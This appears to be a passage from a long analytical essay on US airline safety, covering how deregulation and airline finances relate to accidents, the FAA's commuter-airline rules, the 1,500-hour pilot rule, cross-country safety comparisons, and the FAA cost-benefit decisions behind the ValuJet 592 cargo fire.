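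Critics of deregulation can fairly say that progress in reducing accidents stalled after it took effect. Savage attributes this to technology, because jets and better air traffic control had brought the big gains of the 1960s and 1970s and nothing comparable followed. In 1996 airlines still relied on the same Boeing 727s and DC-9s as in 1980. To blame deregulation, a critic would have to argue that protected airlines would have replaced those jets sooner with safer ones. Savage thinks this is implausible, since fuel was getting cheaper and any airline therefore had a reason to keep its old planes. He is probably right, but none of the trend regressions can confirm it.

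### Looking for skimping directly

If airlines skimp on maintenance, more accidents should begin with equipment failure. Rose describes a study by Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn that sorted accidents by the event that started them. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, the established airlines' accident rate fell by 54%, and their rate of accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%.

A 1993 doctoral thesis, by contrast, found that deregulation had made safety worse by a small but statistically significant amount, too little to justify bringing back fare controls. It tested whether accidents with causes under the airlines' control departed from their trend after 1978. Both results could be right, because Oster and Zorn compared two periods without allowing for the long decline in accidents. Accidents under the airlines' control may have become rarer after 1978 but fallen more slowly than before.

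In another study in Rose's review, Kennet followed the complete histories of 42 Pratt & Whitney jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, the engines went longer between workshop visits but were no more likely to shut down. At least for these engines, the airlines seem to have cut work that was not preventing failures. But the sample is small, and poor maintenance can cause other problems besides engine shutdowns.

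Insurers did not act as if flying had become more dangerous. McKenzie cites an estimate by Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston that premiums were 22% lower than they would have been without deregulation. Because insurers mostly price the risk of the whole industry, premiums are a reasonable guide to the effect of a change that applied to every airline, though a poor one to the safety of any single airline.

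Savage nevertheless suspects that the country was "lucky" in the early 1980s. An airline near collapse may still have well-kept planes and well-trained crews from better years, so cuts in maintenance and training may take time to cause accidents. Some of the weakest airlines went out of business before that could happen.

### Do poorer airlines have more accidents?

Industry averages could hide trouble at a few struggling carriers. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for it in the records of 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986. The study measured financial health by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, and estimated

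expected accidents = departures × exp(b₀ + b₁ × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors included the year, the average length of flights, the airline's past experience, and how much it flew abroad or in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high. The estimate of b₁ was −0.969. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher could expect 7.4% fewer accidents the next year, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The result was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Earlier studies had found no such link, but they covered fewer airlines over shorter periods, and accidents are so rare that a small sample can easily miss an effect of this size.

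The link looked strongest at the smallest of the 35 airlines and absent at the largest, but there were too few accidents to rule out an equal effect at all of them. Rose therefore turned to incidents, which are hazardous events that fall short of an accident and happen far more often. At 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small carriers and 2–3% fewer at medium ones. At large carriers, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. Airlines decide what to report, so part of this pattern may reflect how honestly they report rather than how safely they fly.

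Rose suggests that the FAA may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that these airlines can borrow more easily in a bad year. The finding supports the argument for regulation if closer inspection protects safety at large airlines, but if easier borrowing does, it shows only that rich companies can afford to be careful.

A crash can also reduce profits, so a link between low profits and accidents does not prove that low profits make airlines careless. Rose dealt with this by using the previous year's margin, which this year's accidents cannot have affected. Bad managers may also be poor at both making money and preventing accidents. To allow for that, Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, and the effect became larger. Neither check rules out a problem that lasts several years. A badly run training program, for example, might cause accidents in the first year that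 hurt the airline's profits and more accidents in the second.

Even if low profits do lead to more accidents, airlines are not necessarily cutting corners on safety. Savage notes that three-quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation, when prosperous airlines may have been quicker to buy the safer second-generation jets. Poorer airlines would then have had more accidents because they were still flying older planes. *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* reports some evidence from formal tests of causation that profitability affects accidents, but none from the tests that looked at those two variables alone.

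Later research mostly supports Rose. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used more years of data from after deregulation and again found that less profitable airlines were less safe, especially the smaller regional ones. They also found that accidents per departure had been rising since 1978, whereas Savage found a plateau. Khadivar, Murphy and Walker (2024), in *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, studied 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016 and found fewer accidents at profitable airlines.

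Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a different pattern at 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU, accident risk was highest when an airline was close to its profit target and fell as profits moved further above or below it. Madsen suggests that people take risks to reach a goal they are close to, often without realizing it. If he is right, an airline in deep financial trouble may be safer than one about to hit its target, which fits poorly with the idea that near-bankrupt owners gamble because they have little left to lose.

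Studying fuel prices avoids the problem of reverse causation, because a crash at a US airline does not make oil more expensive. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, compared fuel prices with monthly accidents and serious incidents at all Part 121 airlines from 1990 to 2014. A 10% rise in the price of jet fuel was followed three months later by 8–9% more of these events, or roughly one extra event every two months. Higher fuel prices were also associated with more violations of workplace safety rules per inspection, which Stamolampros takes as a sign that managers were economizing. The link with accidents and incidents is fragile, because it was significant only at a delay of three months. Changes in airline market concentration had no significant effect at the usual 5% level.

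All the US airlines in these studies operated under FAA rules, yet their safety still varied somewhat with their finances, so the rules evidently left them room to economize. This counts against both the view that an airline's fear of a crash always outweighs short-term financial pressure and the view that the rules alone determine how safe an airline is.

### New airlines

Kanafani and Keeler compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones from 1982 to 1985. The new airlines did no worse on accidents or FAA inspections, and there was weak evidence that they spent relatively more on maintenance. In another study in Rose's review, Evans estimated that new airlines had less than half the accident rate of established carriers, other things equal. Evans thought the FAA might be watching newly certified airlines more closely.

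The new jet airlines looked much worse when judged by passenger deaths. In *Airline Safety* (1989), Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins measured the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed. From 1979 to 1986, this risk was twelve times as high on the new airlines as on the established national ones. They concluded that the new airlines had cut the recent improvement in domestic jet safety by nearly half.

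However, only three of the 19 new airlines had a fatal crash, one each, and the rate was high because new airlines flew so little. The result also depends on which companies count as new. Studies of fatal risk included World, which had two accidents. It was a former charter airline with long experience but was new to scheduled flights between states. The twelvefold difference was statistically significant, but it is a weak basis for judging new airlines in general.

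McKenzie objected that established airlines might owe some of their good safety record to deregulation, which let them grow and gain experience. Rose's 1990 study gives this limited support, since more experienced airlines had fewer fatal accidents but experience had no clear effect on accidents overall.

New airlines of the early 1990s did worse than their predecessors on the broader measure. Savage calculated these rates for 1991 to 1995:

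| Per 100,000 departures | Established jet airlines | New jet airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and incidents | 5.05 | 7.59 |
| Near midair collisions | 0.99 | 1.70 |
| Pilot deviations from FAA rules | 2.46 | 1.48 |

The rate of accidents and incidents was 50% higher at the new airlines, among them ValuJet. Their pilots broke FAA rules less often, though, and near collisions depend partly on where an airline flies and may not be its fault. Savage called this a quick analysis, and the averages do not adjust for differences in routes or aircraft. But the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 1996 that jet airlines less than five years old also had more incidents, and that the FAA took more enforcement actions against them. The report described problems with the FAA's inspection program that had gone unresolved for nearly a decade. Poor oversight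 may therefore partly explain the contrast between the two generations, although no study has isolated its effect.

### Lives lost in the air and saved on the road

Cheaper fares also led people to fly instead of driving. In the late 1980s, cars had 12.8 deaths per billion passenger miles and airlines 0.27, so even a small shift could save many lives. Savage compared this gain with his estimates of the harm deregulation did within aviation.

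| Effect of deregulation | Main assumption | Change in deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| New jet airlines | 145,000 departures a year with 50% more accidents | +1.3 |
| Airlines recently in bankruptcy | 960,000 departures a year with 14.8% more accidents | +2.5 |
| Part 135 planes replacing jets | 8.5 to 20.2 million boardings a year | +5.2 to +8 |
| Less driving | 2.2% fewer car miles between cities | −205 to −307 |
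| Net effect | | −193 to −298 |

For the first two rows, he multiplied the departures by the average of 17.7 deaths per million and by the extra risk. For new airlines, that is 0.145 × 17.7 × 0.5, or about 1.3 deaths. The three aviation rows total 9 to 12 deaths a year.

These figures are crude, as Savage says. The 14.8% comes from Rose's study of profits, which found no clear effect at the largest airlines, so the second row may be too high. The first row may be too low, since new airlines would account for about 28 extra deaths a year if they had twelve times the usual death risk, as Barnett and Higgins found for the 1980s. The aviation total would then be 36 to 39.

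The estimate for driving comes from Bylow and Savage (1991), in *The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities*. They estimated that deregulation had cut fares by 8.6% and increased the number of flights by 6.7%. Using a model of travel between cities, they calculated that this led to 104 billion fewer car miles over 11 years. Those miles would have caused 275 deaths a year at the average death rate on US roads, or 400 at the higher rate on rural roads. Finally, they reduced both figures by about a quarter, because people who fly tend to be safer drivers than average.

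The first step is the weakest. The model had only 24 years of data, and it treats any lasting change after 1978 that its other variables do not explain as an effect of deregulation. The increase in flights was not statistically significant.

Other estimates range widely. McKenzie and John Warner put the saving at 1,700 lives a year, which Rose found implausible because it would mean that former drivers made up most of the growth in air travel. McKenzie also estimated a saving of 27 lives a year, based on an FAA panel's opinion that only 5% of additional family air travel replaced driving. That is more than Savage's 9 to 12 deaths, but less than the 36 to 39 that follow from the twelvefold risk. Deregulation very probably saved lives overall, though some combinations of published estimates give a net loss of life.

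Economists who defend the Act also weigh safety against its cost, an argument that would hold even if nobody had switched from driving to flying. Alfred Kahn, the Act's chief architect, suggested that airlines with protected fares may have spent more on safety than it was worth. Savage values the 9 to 12 deaths a year at $4 million each, a total of at most $48 million, and compares this with $22 billion a year in benefits to travelers and airlines.

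Lower fares saved lives on the road while the safety rules stayed the same, so those saved lives do not show that the rules are unnecessary. They do matter when judging any rule that raises fares, because higher fares may lead some people to drive instead.

### The trend since the 1990s

US airline passengers flew almost 35 times as many miles in the mid-1990s as in the early 1950s, but about the same number were killed each year, roughly 110. Savage thought at the time that the next big advance in safety had yet to come. The number of deaths soon fell well below that. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, no passenger died on a US carrier's commercial flight through 2014, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. The Washington collision of January 2025 was a terrible exception to a record far better than that of the 1990s.

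Airlines set their own fares throughout these years, both when accident rates stayed flat in the 1980s and when deaths later fell almost to zero, so fare deregulation alone cannot explain the plateau. Nance's prediction that cheap tickets would bring a lasting rise in deaths was wrong.

Supporters of the self-interest argument can point out that accidents did not increase even though inspections became scarcer as competition grew. This is stronger evidence for them than the good record alone, because it suggests that airlines behaved well even when inspectors weren't looking. Supporters of the regulation argument can answer that the safety rules remained in force, and that smaller airlines' safety did suffer when money was short. Without minimum standards, those airlines might have cut back on safety much more.

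Resolving the dispute requires knowing how far airlines exceeded the FAA's minimum safety requirements. Rose notes that market incentives alone determine an airline's spending on safety only if it wants to do more than the FAA requires. The rules had little effect if most airlines were well above the minimum, but they may have prevented the crashes that Nance predicted if most were just meeting it. None of the studies measured this margin, and it cannot be inferred from accident counts.

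## Accident rates under weaker and stronger rules

For about two decades after 1978, small scheduled airlines in the US followed weaker safety rules than large ones. Comparing the two groups' accident rates comes closer to testing the effect of the rules than studying the 1978 deregulation does. But the small airlines also flew different aircraft to different airports, so any difference in accident rates may not be due to the rules alone.

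### The commuter airlines and the 1978 rules

Part 135 began as rules for air taxis, which flew on request in planes with fewer than 10 passenger seats. In the late 1960s, manufacturers began to build planes that were light enough to count as small but had nearly 20 seats. Some air taxi companies used them to run scheduled services under Part 135's easier rules. After deregulation, large airlines dropped many routes to small towns, and these commuter airlines took them over.

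Savage writes that flying on a commuter airline in the late 1970s was, by any measure, at least six times as risky as flying on a large jet airline. The FAA rewrote Part 135 in 1978, tightening requirements for pilot training, maintenance, management and safety equipment. It then recertified every commuter airline under the new standards, according to *Commuter and Large Air Carriers* (Moore, 1995), a research report for Congress. By 1995 the FAA had made about 40 more changes, including requirements for cockpit voice recorders and for devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

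Commuter airlines had one fatal accident per 92,000 flight hours in 1978 and one per 775,000 in 1994. Their accident rate per departure fell by three quarters from 1980 to 1993. But it was still twice that of domestic Part 121 airlines, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994). The board accepted that the rules did not explain all of the difference. Commuter planes fly lower and cannot always climb above bad weather, and many of the airports they use lack sophisticated landing aids.

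The board also visited 21 commuter airlines and found problems that stricter rules could address. Part 135 let an airline cut a pilot's rest to eight hours to cope with unexpected delays, but many airlines planned their schedules around the shorter rest. Some pilots had 15 minutes or less between flights to do their calculations and oversee the baggage. They told the board they would feel more confident if a licensed dispatcher checked their fuel and weight figures, as happened at large airlines.

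### The 1995 rule

Three commuter crashes brought the issue to public attention. By the FAA's count, 18 people died at Hibbing, Minnesota, in December 1993 and five at Columbus, Ohio, a month later. Another 15 died at Raleigh-Durham in December 1994. The FAA proposed new rules in March 1995 and made them final that December in *Commuter Operations and General Certification and Operations Requirements* (1995). Scheduled flights in planes with 10 or more passenger seats had to move to Part 121, and most of Part 121's requirements took effect for them within 15 months.

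| | Under Part 135 | After the move to Part 121 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight planning | The pilot's responsibility | A licensed dispatcher must also authorize each flight |
| Pilots' age | No limit | Under 60, with existing pilots exempt until December 1999 |
| Pilots' hours and rest | Part 135 limits | No change until the FAA finished a separate rule |
| Mechanics' time off | No requirement | 24 hours in every seven days, or the equivalent over a month |
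| Weather equipment, 10–19 seats | Radar or a thunderstorm detector | Radar, except in Alaska and Hawaii |
| Fire-resistant seat cushions, 10–19 seats | Not required | Required within 15 years |

A companion rule raised training standards. Planes also had to meet stricter limits on takeoff weight and runway length. Under international standards very similar to these limits, a fully loaded Beech 1900-C needed a 5,900-foot runway in conditions where Part 135 allowed 4,700 feet. The FAA gave older models 15 years to comply.

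The agency put the cost at $118 million over 15 years, including $43 million for dispatchers. It expected this to add 62 cents to a one-way ticket on a plane with 10 to 19 seats and 30 cents on one with 20 to 30. It estimated the benefit from the difference in accident rates:

accidents prevented = (Part 135 rate − Part 121 rate) × future commuter departures

The rule would prevent 67 accidents over 15 years, a benefit worth $588 million, if the commuters' accident rate fell all the way to that of Part 121 planes with 31 to 60 seats. The FAA did not promise that it would. With future sums discounted, the cost was $75 million and the benefit $350 million, so the rule would pay for itself if it closed 21% of the gap between the two accident rates.

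The FAA also calculated that the commuter, training and rest rules together needed to close 17% of the gap to justify their cost, because it expected the rest rule to save airlines $51 million. But it never adopted that rule, and without the savings the other two cost $109 million and had to close 31% of the gap.

### What the opponents said

The dispute over Part 121 was mostly about planes with fewer than 20 seats, and nobody specifically objected to moving those with 20 to 30 seats. According to Lopez, the Regional Airline Association said that fireproof seats for a 19-seat plane would cost at least $50,000, while the FAA estimated $20,000. An association of small-aircraft manufacturers complained that the FAA had not shown that the new rules would have prevented any actual accident. The manufacturer Raytheon warned that airlines might switch to nine-seat piston aircraft, which the rule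 did not cover.

Raytheon's warning was serious because, by the FAA's own figures, planes with fewer than 10 seats had 14 times the accident rate of commuter planes with 10 to 15 seats. The agency agreed that moving too fast could make flying more dangerous, which was one reason for the 15-year deadlines. It also admitted that it had "severely underestimated" the cost of emergency lighting and dropped that requirement for planes with 10 to 19 seats. These changes support Crandall and Winston's point that airlines know more than the regulator, but also show that the regulator can learn from the airlines' objections.

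The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for limited government, opposed the whole proposal. It argued that commuter flying had become safer because of growing experience, better technical knowledge and public demand, not because of FAA rules. It said airlines that wanted to exceed Part 135 could do so and advertise the fact. The institute quoted a regional airline operator whose revenue had fallen 12% after the previous autumn's crashes.

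The FAA partly agreed. It wrote that most Americans would stop flying if flying became nearly as dangerous as driving, and that the industry's awareness of this "is the main reason that air transportation is safe". Some commuter airlines already exceeded Part 135's requirements. American Eagle, for example, said it applied Part 121 limits to its commuter pilots' hours. But the FAA noted that no Part 135 commuter airline met all the Part 121 standards.

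The institute's other objection was that higher fares would push passengers onto the roads. It calculated that if an airline stopped flying between Boston and two small towns in Maine, 10,500 people a year would drive instead, at nearly 40 times the risk. At the institute's death rates, that would mean about one extra death every 18 years. Its ratio is based on the death rate for flying in general, but with Savage's figure for Part 135 flights, driving is about 15 times as dangerous as flying.

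The same method works for a small fare rise. If the average ticket costs $100 and a 1% rise in fares cuts passenger numbers by 2%, in line with the estimates the institute cites, an extra 62 cents would lead about 12,000 of every million passengers to give up flying. About 8,600 of them would drive instead, and driving the average commuter journey of 240 miles would cause about 0.05 deaths among them. Commuter flights caused 0.38 deaths per million boardings, so the rule had to cut that risk by about 13% to save lives overall. The institute was right that the FAA should have counted the road deaths, but those deaths do not show that the rule would do net harm.

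### Rules or better aircraft?

Savage credits the fall in commuter accidents mainly to better aircraft. As traffic grew, airlines bought larger planes with turboprops, jet-type engines that drive a propeller and are more reliable than piston engines. About three-quarters of the commuter fleet had piston engines in 1978, but by 1994 nearly three-quarters had turboprops. Over the same years, the share of commuter passenger miles flown in planes with fewer than 20 seats fell from 80% to about 20%.

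A change of fleet can greatly reduce an average accident rate on its own. Take the FAA's estimate that the smallest planes are 14 times as risky as larger ones, and suppose that their share of commuter flights falls from 50% to 10%. If the risk on a larger plane is 1, the average risk falls from

0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 1 = 7.5

to

0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.3

This is a fall of 69%, although neither type of plane has become safer. The actual fall between 1980 and 1993 was 75%. The shares in this example are invented, but they show that new aircraft could explain most of the improvement.

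The FAA's accident rates for 1986 to 1994 offer another way to separate the effect of the rules from that of the aircraft:

| Passenger seats | Operating rules | Accidents per 100,000 departures |
|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | Part 135 | 0.32 |
| 20–30 | Part 135 | 0.17 |
| 31–60 | Part 121 | 0.13 |

Of the total difference of 0.19 in accident rates, 0.15 lies between two groups that both flew under Part 135. The drop at 30 seats, where Part 121 began, was smaller, which suggests that the operating rules didn't make the biggest difference. But rules may explain some of the 0.15, because planes with 19 or fewer seats could meet less strict design standards. Large airlines also required some of their commuter partners to exceed Part 135, which would narrow the difference at 30 seats.

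Airlines that switched categories distort the comparison further. Most of the larger commuter airlines moved from Part 135 to Part 121 after 1990. From 1991 to 1995, Part 121 commuters had 2.38 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, less than half the rate of established jet airlines. If they were already that safe when they switched, their move would have raised the average rate under Part 135 and lowered it under Part 121, widening the gap even if no flights became more dangerous.

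The size of the gap also depends on the measure. These are Savage's figures for 1992 to 1996:

| | Part 121 | Part 135 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per million departures | 2.98 | 4.41 | 1.5 |
| Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.34 | 1.06 | 3.1 |
| Passenger deaths per million boardings | 0.26 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Passenger deaths per billion passenger miles | 0.27 | 1.56 | 5.8 |

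The last ratio is so high mainly because commuter flights are short. Savage also notes that the jet services the commuters replaced made more stops on the way. When those extra takeoffs and landings are taken into account, a commuter passenger was only about 20% more likely to die than a passenger on a large airline.

The 1995 rule ended this comparison because it put more than 98% of commuter airline flying under Part 121. The risk of death on domestic propeller flights in rich countries fell from 1 in 2.5 million in the 1990s to 1 in 5 million in 2000–04, according to Barnett (2005). But those figures cover more countries than the US, and jets became safer too.

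In 2011, scheduled flights still under Part 135 had 2.3 times the Part 121 accident rate per departure and eight times the rate per flight hour, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Absolute Zero*. Neither group had any deaths that year. Most of these Part 135 planes had nine or fewer seats, so these figures do not show whether moving larger planes to Part 121 made them safer.

Moore calls the changes to Part 135 an important factor in the commuter airlines' improvement, but gives no estimate of their effect. The institute's claim that they contributed nothing is no better supported. Better training and a second person checking the flight plan very probably prevented some accidents. The aircraft probably mattered more than these changes, but no available figure isolates the effect of either the 1978 or the 1995 rules.

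### Colgan Air and the 1,500-hour rule

The 1995 rule set the same minimum for regional and large airlines, but large airlines could still do more than it required. Moore had pointed out that commuter pilots were less experienced on average, because many used the job to gain the flying hours that large airlines demanded. He listed this as a difference between the airlines rather than between the rules they had to follow.

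On February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. Colgan was flying the route for Continental, under Part 121. As the plane slowed on its approach, a stall warning went off, and the captain pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The NTSB found that this error caused the crash. The captain had failed several flight tests, and the first officer had traveled overnight from Seattle to start work at Newark. The board concluded that fatigue had probably affected both pilots, but could not determine how much it had contributed to the crash.

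Congress responded in 2010 with a law that led to the new limits on pilots' hours and required more flying experience. Since 2013, a first officer at a Part 121 airline has generally needed 1,500 hours of flight time, up from 250. Military pilots need 750 hours, and graduates of approved university aviation programs need 1,000 or 1,250.

Both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours when they crashed, so the rule would not have kept them out of the cockpit that night. Its supporters reply that Colgan had hired the captain with only about 600 hours, which the rule would have prevented. He might have learned more before carrying passengers, or never joined an airline.

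The years without fatal crashes began in 2009, more than four years before the rule took effect, although the pilots' union credits the rule for them. Congress ordered the FAA to write the rule, and the FAA said it could not find a measurable relationship between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents.

Regional airlines cite research by aviation universities on how newly hired pilots performed in airline training. Pilots with more hours did not generally do better, and graduates of university programs who had fewer hours often needed less extra training. This suggests that the kind of experience matters more than the amount, since many pilots build their hours by teaching beginners in small planes. But pilots who do well in training may not have fewer crashes. Both sides also have money at stake, because a shortage of qualified pilots raises wages, while a lower requirement would bring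 universities more students and airlines more applicants.

European airlines hire first officers with around 200 hours and have very good safety records, so the 1,500-hour minimum is not necessary for safe flying. It might still help in a country that trains its pilots differently.

### Comparing countries

Safety varies much more between countries than between Part 121 and Part 135. Arnold Barnett, who studied the new airlines of the 1980s with Mary Higgins, measured each country's death risk per flight:

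death risk = sum of the share of passengers killed in each crash ÷ number of flights

A crash that kills everyone aboard counts as 1, and one that kills a quarter of the passengers counts as 0.25. From 2000 to 2007 the worldwide risk was about 1 in 3 million, according to Barnett (2010), in *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records*. Few if any countries were close to that average, so he divided them into three groups. The Taipei Times (2010) reported his results for that period, and Barnett (2018) gives newer ones:

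| Group of countries | 2000–07 | Newer figures |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk, including the US | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 24.3 million |
| Middle | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 4.8 million |
| Highest risk | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 800,000 |

The groups may not contain the same countries in both periods, and the numbers are less exact than they look. Barnett (2015), for example, puts the risk in rich countries in 2000–07 at 1 in 10 million. The worldwide risk fell to one death per 13.7 million boardings in 2018–22, according to MIT's *Study*. Barnett suggests several reasons for the decline, including collision avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and NTSB.

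The safest countries generally have strong regulators, but they are also rich. They can afford newer planes, better airports, more radar and well-trained mechanics, all of which could prevent crashes regardless of the rules. Wealth is therefore a confounder that could make regulation look more effective than it is.

Wealth does not fully explain differences in safety. In an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, Barnett reported that some countries were approaching rich countries in income or life expectancy but had safety records much closer to those of the poorest countries. Weak regulation could be the reason, but so could slow improvements to airports or differences in national culture, which Barnett also considered.

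Flights between rich and developing countries allow a better comparison, because airlines from both fly the same routes. From 2000 to 2004, the death risk on those flights was 1 in 1.5 million for both groups of airlines, according to Barnett (2006). Across all their flights from 2000 to 2005, rich-country airlines had a death risk of 1 in 13 million. Their passengers were therefore roughly nine times as likely to die on these routes as on the airlines' flights in general, even though the home regulators were the same.

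This makes it less likely that home regulators account for the whole difference between countries. Airports, air traffic control and terrain probably explain much of it. But the developing-country airlines on these routes may have been the best in their countries, and they had to satisfy foreign authorities before they could land. Crashes are also so rare that the equal figures could partly be a coincidence.

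International audits measure regulation more directly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, scores governments on how well they license, inspect and supervise their airlines. If countries with higher scores had fewer accidents, that would support the argument that regulation makes flying safer, but wealth could also explain the difference, because a country that can afford more inspectors can usually afford better radar. A convincing study would have to compare countries with similar incomes and traffic, or follow one country before and after it reformed its regulator.

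IATA audits airlines rather than governments, and it regularly reports lower accident rates among those that pass. The audit is mandatory for its members but optional for other airlines. Careful airlines may be more willing to apply, so the lower rates do not show how much the audit itself improves safety.

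## Two rules the FAA refused because of cost: cargo-hold fire protection and child seats

The commuter airlines show how hard it is to measure what an existing safety rule achieves. Rules that the FAA considered and rejected offer different evidence, because they show what airlines do when nothing compels them to act. In 1993 the FAA decided not to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in the cargo holds of many airliners. Less than three years later, a fire in one of those holds brought down a ValuJet plane and killed 110 people. The agency has also declined to require child seats for infants, and its reasons for that decision have held up much better. In both cases it weighed costs against benefits.

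### How the calculation works

The FAA estimates the benefit of a rule roughly as

benefit = crashes prevented × deaths per crash × value of a statistical life + other losses avoided

The other losses include injuries and wrecked aircraft. The agency also discounts future benefits and costs, because a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in 20 years.

The value of a statistical life reflects what people will pay to make a small risk smaller, not what any particular person is worth. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives that as the current figure, for 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. In January 1993 it was only $2.5 million, according to the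 department's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). The value has risen more than fivefold since then, while consumer prices have little more than doubled, so a rule that failed the cost-benefit test in 1993 might pass it now.

Suppose a safety device would cost airlines $300 million over 20 years and prevent one type of crash, which kills 100 people and destroys a $50 million aircraft. Each crash prevented is worth $1.47 billion, which is $14.2 million for each of the 100 lives plus $50 million for the aircraft. The table leaves out discounting.

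| Assumed frequency without the device | Crashes prevented in 20 years | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 20 years | 1 | $1,470 million | +$1,170 million |
| One in 50 years | 0.4 | $588 million | +$288 million |
| One in 100 years | 0.2 | $294 million | −$6 million |
| One in 200 years | 0.1 | $147 million | −$153 million |

The device is worth buying if such crashes would happen more often than about once in 98 years. Analysts cannot determine a frequency that low from the accident record. If the true frequency is one in 50 years, a given 20-year period has a 67% chance of containing no such crash, and an analyst who relied on that period would estimate the benefit at zero. The period has a 27% chance of containing exactly one, in which case the analyst would estimate a benefit of $1.47 billion, two and a half times the true figure.

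### A fire that made its own oxygen

ValuJet Flight 592, a DC-9, left Miami for Atlanta on May 11, 1996, with five cardboard boxes of oxygen generators in its forward hold. The shipping ticket listed the generators as empty, but nearly all were unused. The NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997) traces the generators to SabreTech, a Miami contractor working on two MD-80s that ValuJet had just bought. Most of the generators on those jets were past their 12-year service life, so SabreTech had removed about 144 of them.

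An oxygen generator is a steel cylinder that supplies oxygen to passengers' masks if the cabin loses pressure. When a passenger pulls on the mask, a cord pulls out a pin and a spring-loaded hammer strikes a small explosive charge. This starts a chemical reaction that releases oxygen and heats the shell to as much as 500°F. A generator can go off by accident if the pin comes out, so mechanics should put a safety cap over the charge before moving an unused generator. SabreTech had no caps in stock and nobody ordered any.

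The boxes went into a Class D hold, a type with no smoke detector or extinguisher. Its lining restricted airflow so that a fire would use up the oxygen inside and die down. This could not work against cargo that produced oxygen as it burned. The design had weaknesses even with ordinary baggage, according to the FAA's *Revised Standards for Cargo or Baggage Compartments in Transport Category Airplanes* (1998). When regulators created Class D in 1952, holds were rarely larger than 200 cubic feet. The DC-9's forward hold was about 560 cubic feet, and a larger hold contains more air to feed a fire. The 1952 standard also required smoke detectors, but regulators soon dropped that requirement.

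The fire probably started between loading, more than half an hour before the first sign of trouble, and the takeoff roll. About six minutes into the flight, the cockpit voice recorder picked up a sound, most likely a tire bursting in the hold. The captain noticed electrical problems 12 seconds later, and 10 seconds after that people in the cabin were shouting "fire". The plane hit the Everglades less than four minutes after the sound.

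The NTSB concluded that a detector would have given the pilots more time to land, or kept them on the ground if the fire began before takeoff. An extinguishing system might not have put out such an intense fire, but it would have slowed it. The board thought the plane would probably not have crashed if it had had both.

### Why the FAA had said no

The NTSB had been worried about these holds since 1980, when a fire on a Saudi Arabian Airlines L-1011 killed all 301 people aboard. The FAA responded over the following years by requiring linings that were harder to burn through. The board objected in 1984, saying that no fire should burn on an aircraft without the crew knowing.

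On February 3, 1988, an American Airlines jet caught fire on its way to Nashville. Someone had shipped hydrogen peroxide without declaring it as hazardous, and it leaked in a Class D hold. The cabin floor became hot and soft, but the plane landed and all 126 people got out. That October the NTSB recommended fire detectors and extinguishing systems in every Class D hold. In August 1993 the FAA refused, because it estimated that compliance would cost more than $350 million and the requirement did not meet the cost-benefit criteria of the executive order then in force. It added that the equipment would give little protection against a fire as severe as one fed by illegally shipped chemicals.

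At $2.5 million a life, the rule would have had to prevent about 140 deaths to justify its estimated cost of $350 million. Even if the FAA had known in 1993 that the ValuJet crash was coming, preventing it would not have been enough. The 110 deaths would have counted as $275 million, the aircraft was worth $4 million, and recovery and cleanup cost a little over $10 million, for a total of about $289 million. The low value placed on a life and the high cost estimate therefore did a lot to defeat the rule, whatever the FAA assumed about how often holds catch fire.

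The FAA was partly right that an extinguisher might not cope with burning chemicals, as the NTSB later conceded. But it could have dealt with the chemicals directly, which would have been much cheaper than refitting the fleet. The agency knew that oxygen generators had started five fires between 1986 and 1994, one of which destroyed a DC-10 on the ground in Chicago. The FAA sent airlines a warning after that fire but did not issue another when it expired a year later. It found that the generators came from aircraft under maintenance, yet in those years it never inspected a maintenance company's handling of hazardous materials. Cost explains these omissions far less well than it explains the refusal to require extinguishers.

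### What the contractor, the airline and the inspectors missed

Several people at SabreTech knew about the missing caps. One mechanic signed a work card certifying that he had followed the removal steps, which included fitting the caps. He told investigators that he had been thinking about whether the jet was fit to fly, and had not checked the old generators. An inspector also signed after a colleague assured him that the stores department would deal with the problem. The boxes then sat in the shipping area until a manager wanted the floor clear for a possible customer's visit. A stock clerk saw green tags marked "Repairable" on the generators, assumed that green meant empty, and packed the generators for Atlanta.

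SabreTech owed ValuJet $2,500 for every day a jet was late. One mechanic described great pressure to finish on time, with 12-hour shifts seven days a week. The NTSB pointed out that the federal rule on mechanics' time off could let them work 26 days in a row.

This is a difficult case for the self-interest argument. ValuJet had strong reasons to avoid a crash, but another company, SabreTech, made the decisive mistakes, and the penalty for being late was clearer there than the danger. ValuJet's interest in safety could have led it to supervise SabreTech closely. It had three representatives there, and one said he had seen generators without caps and had asked for the boxes to be moved. SabreTech's managers denied that he had spoken to them.

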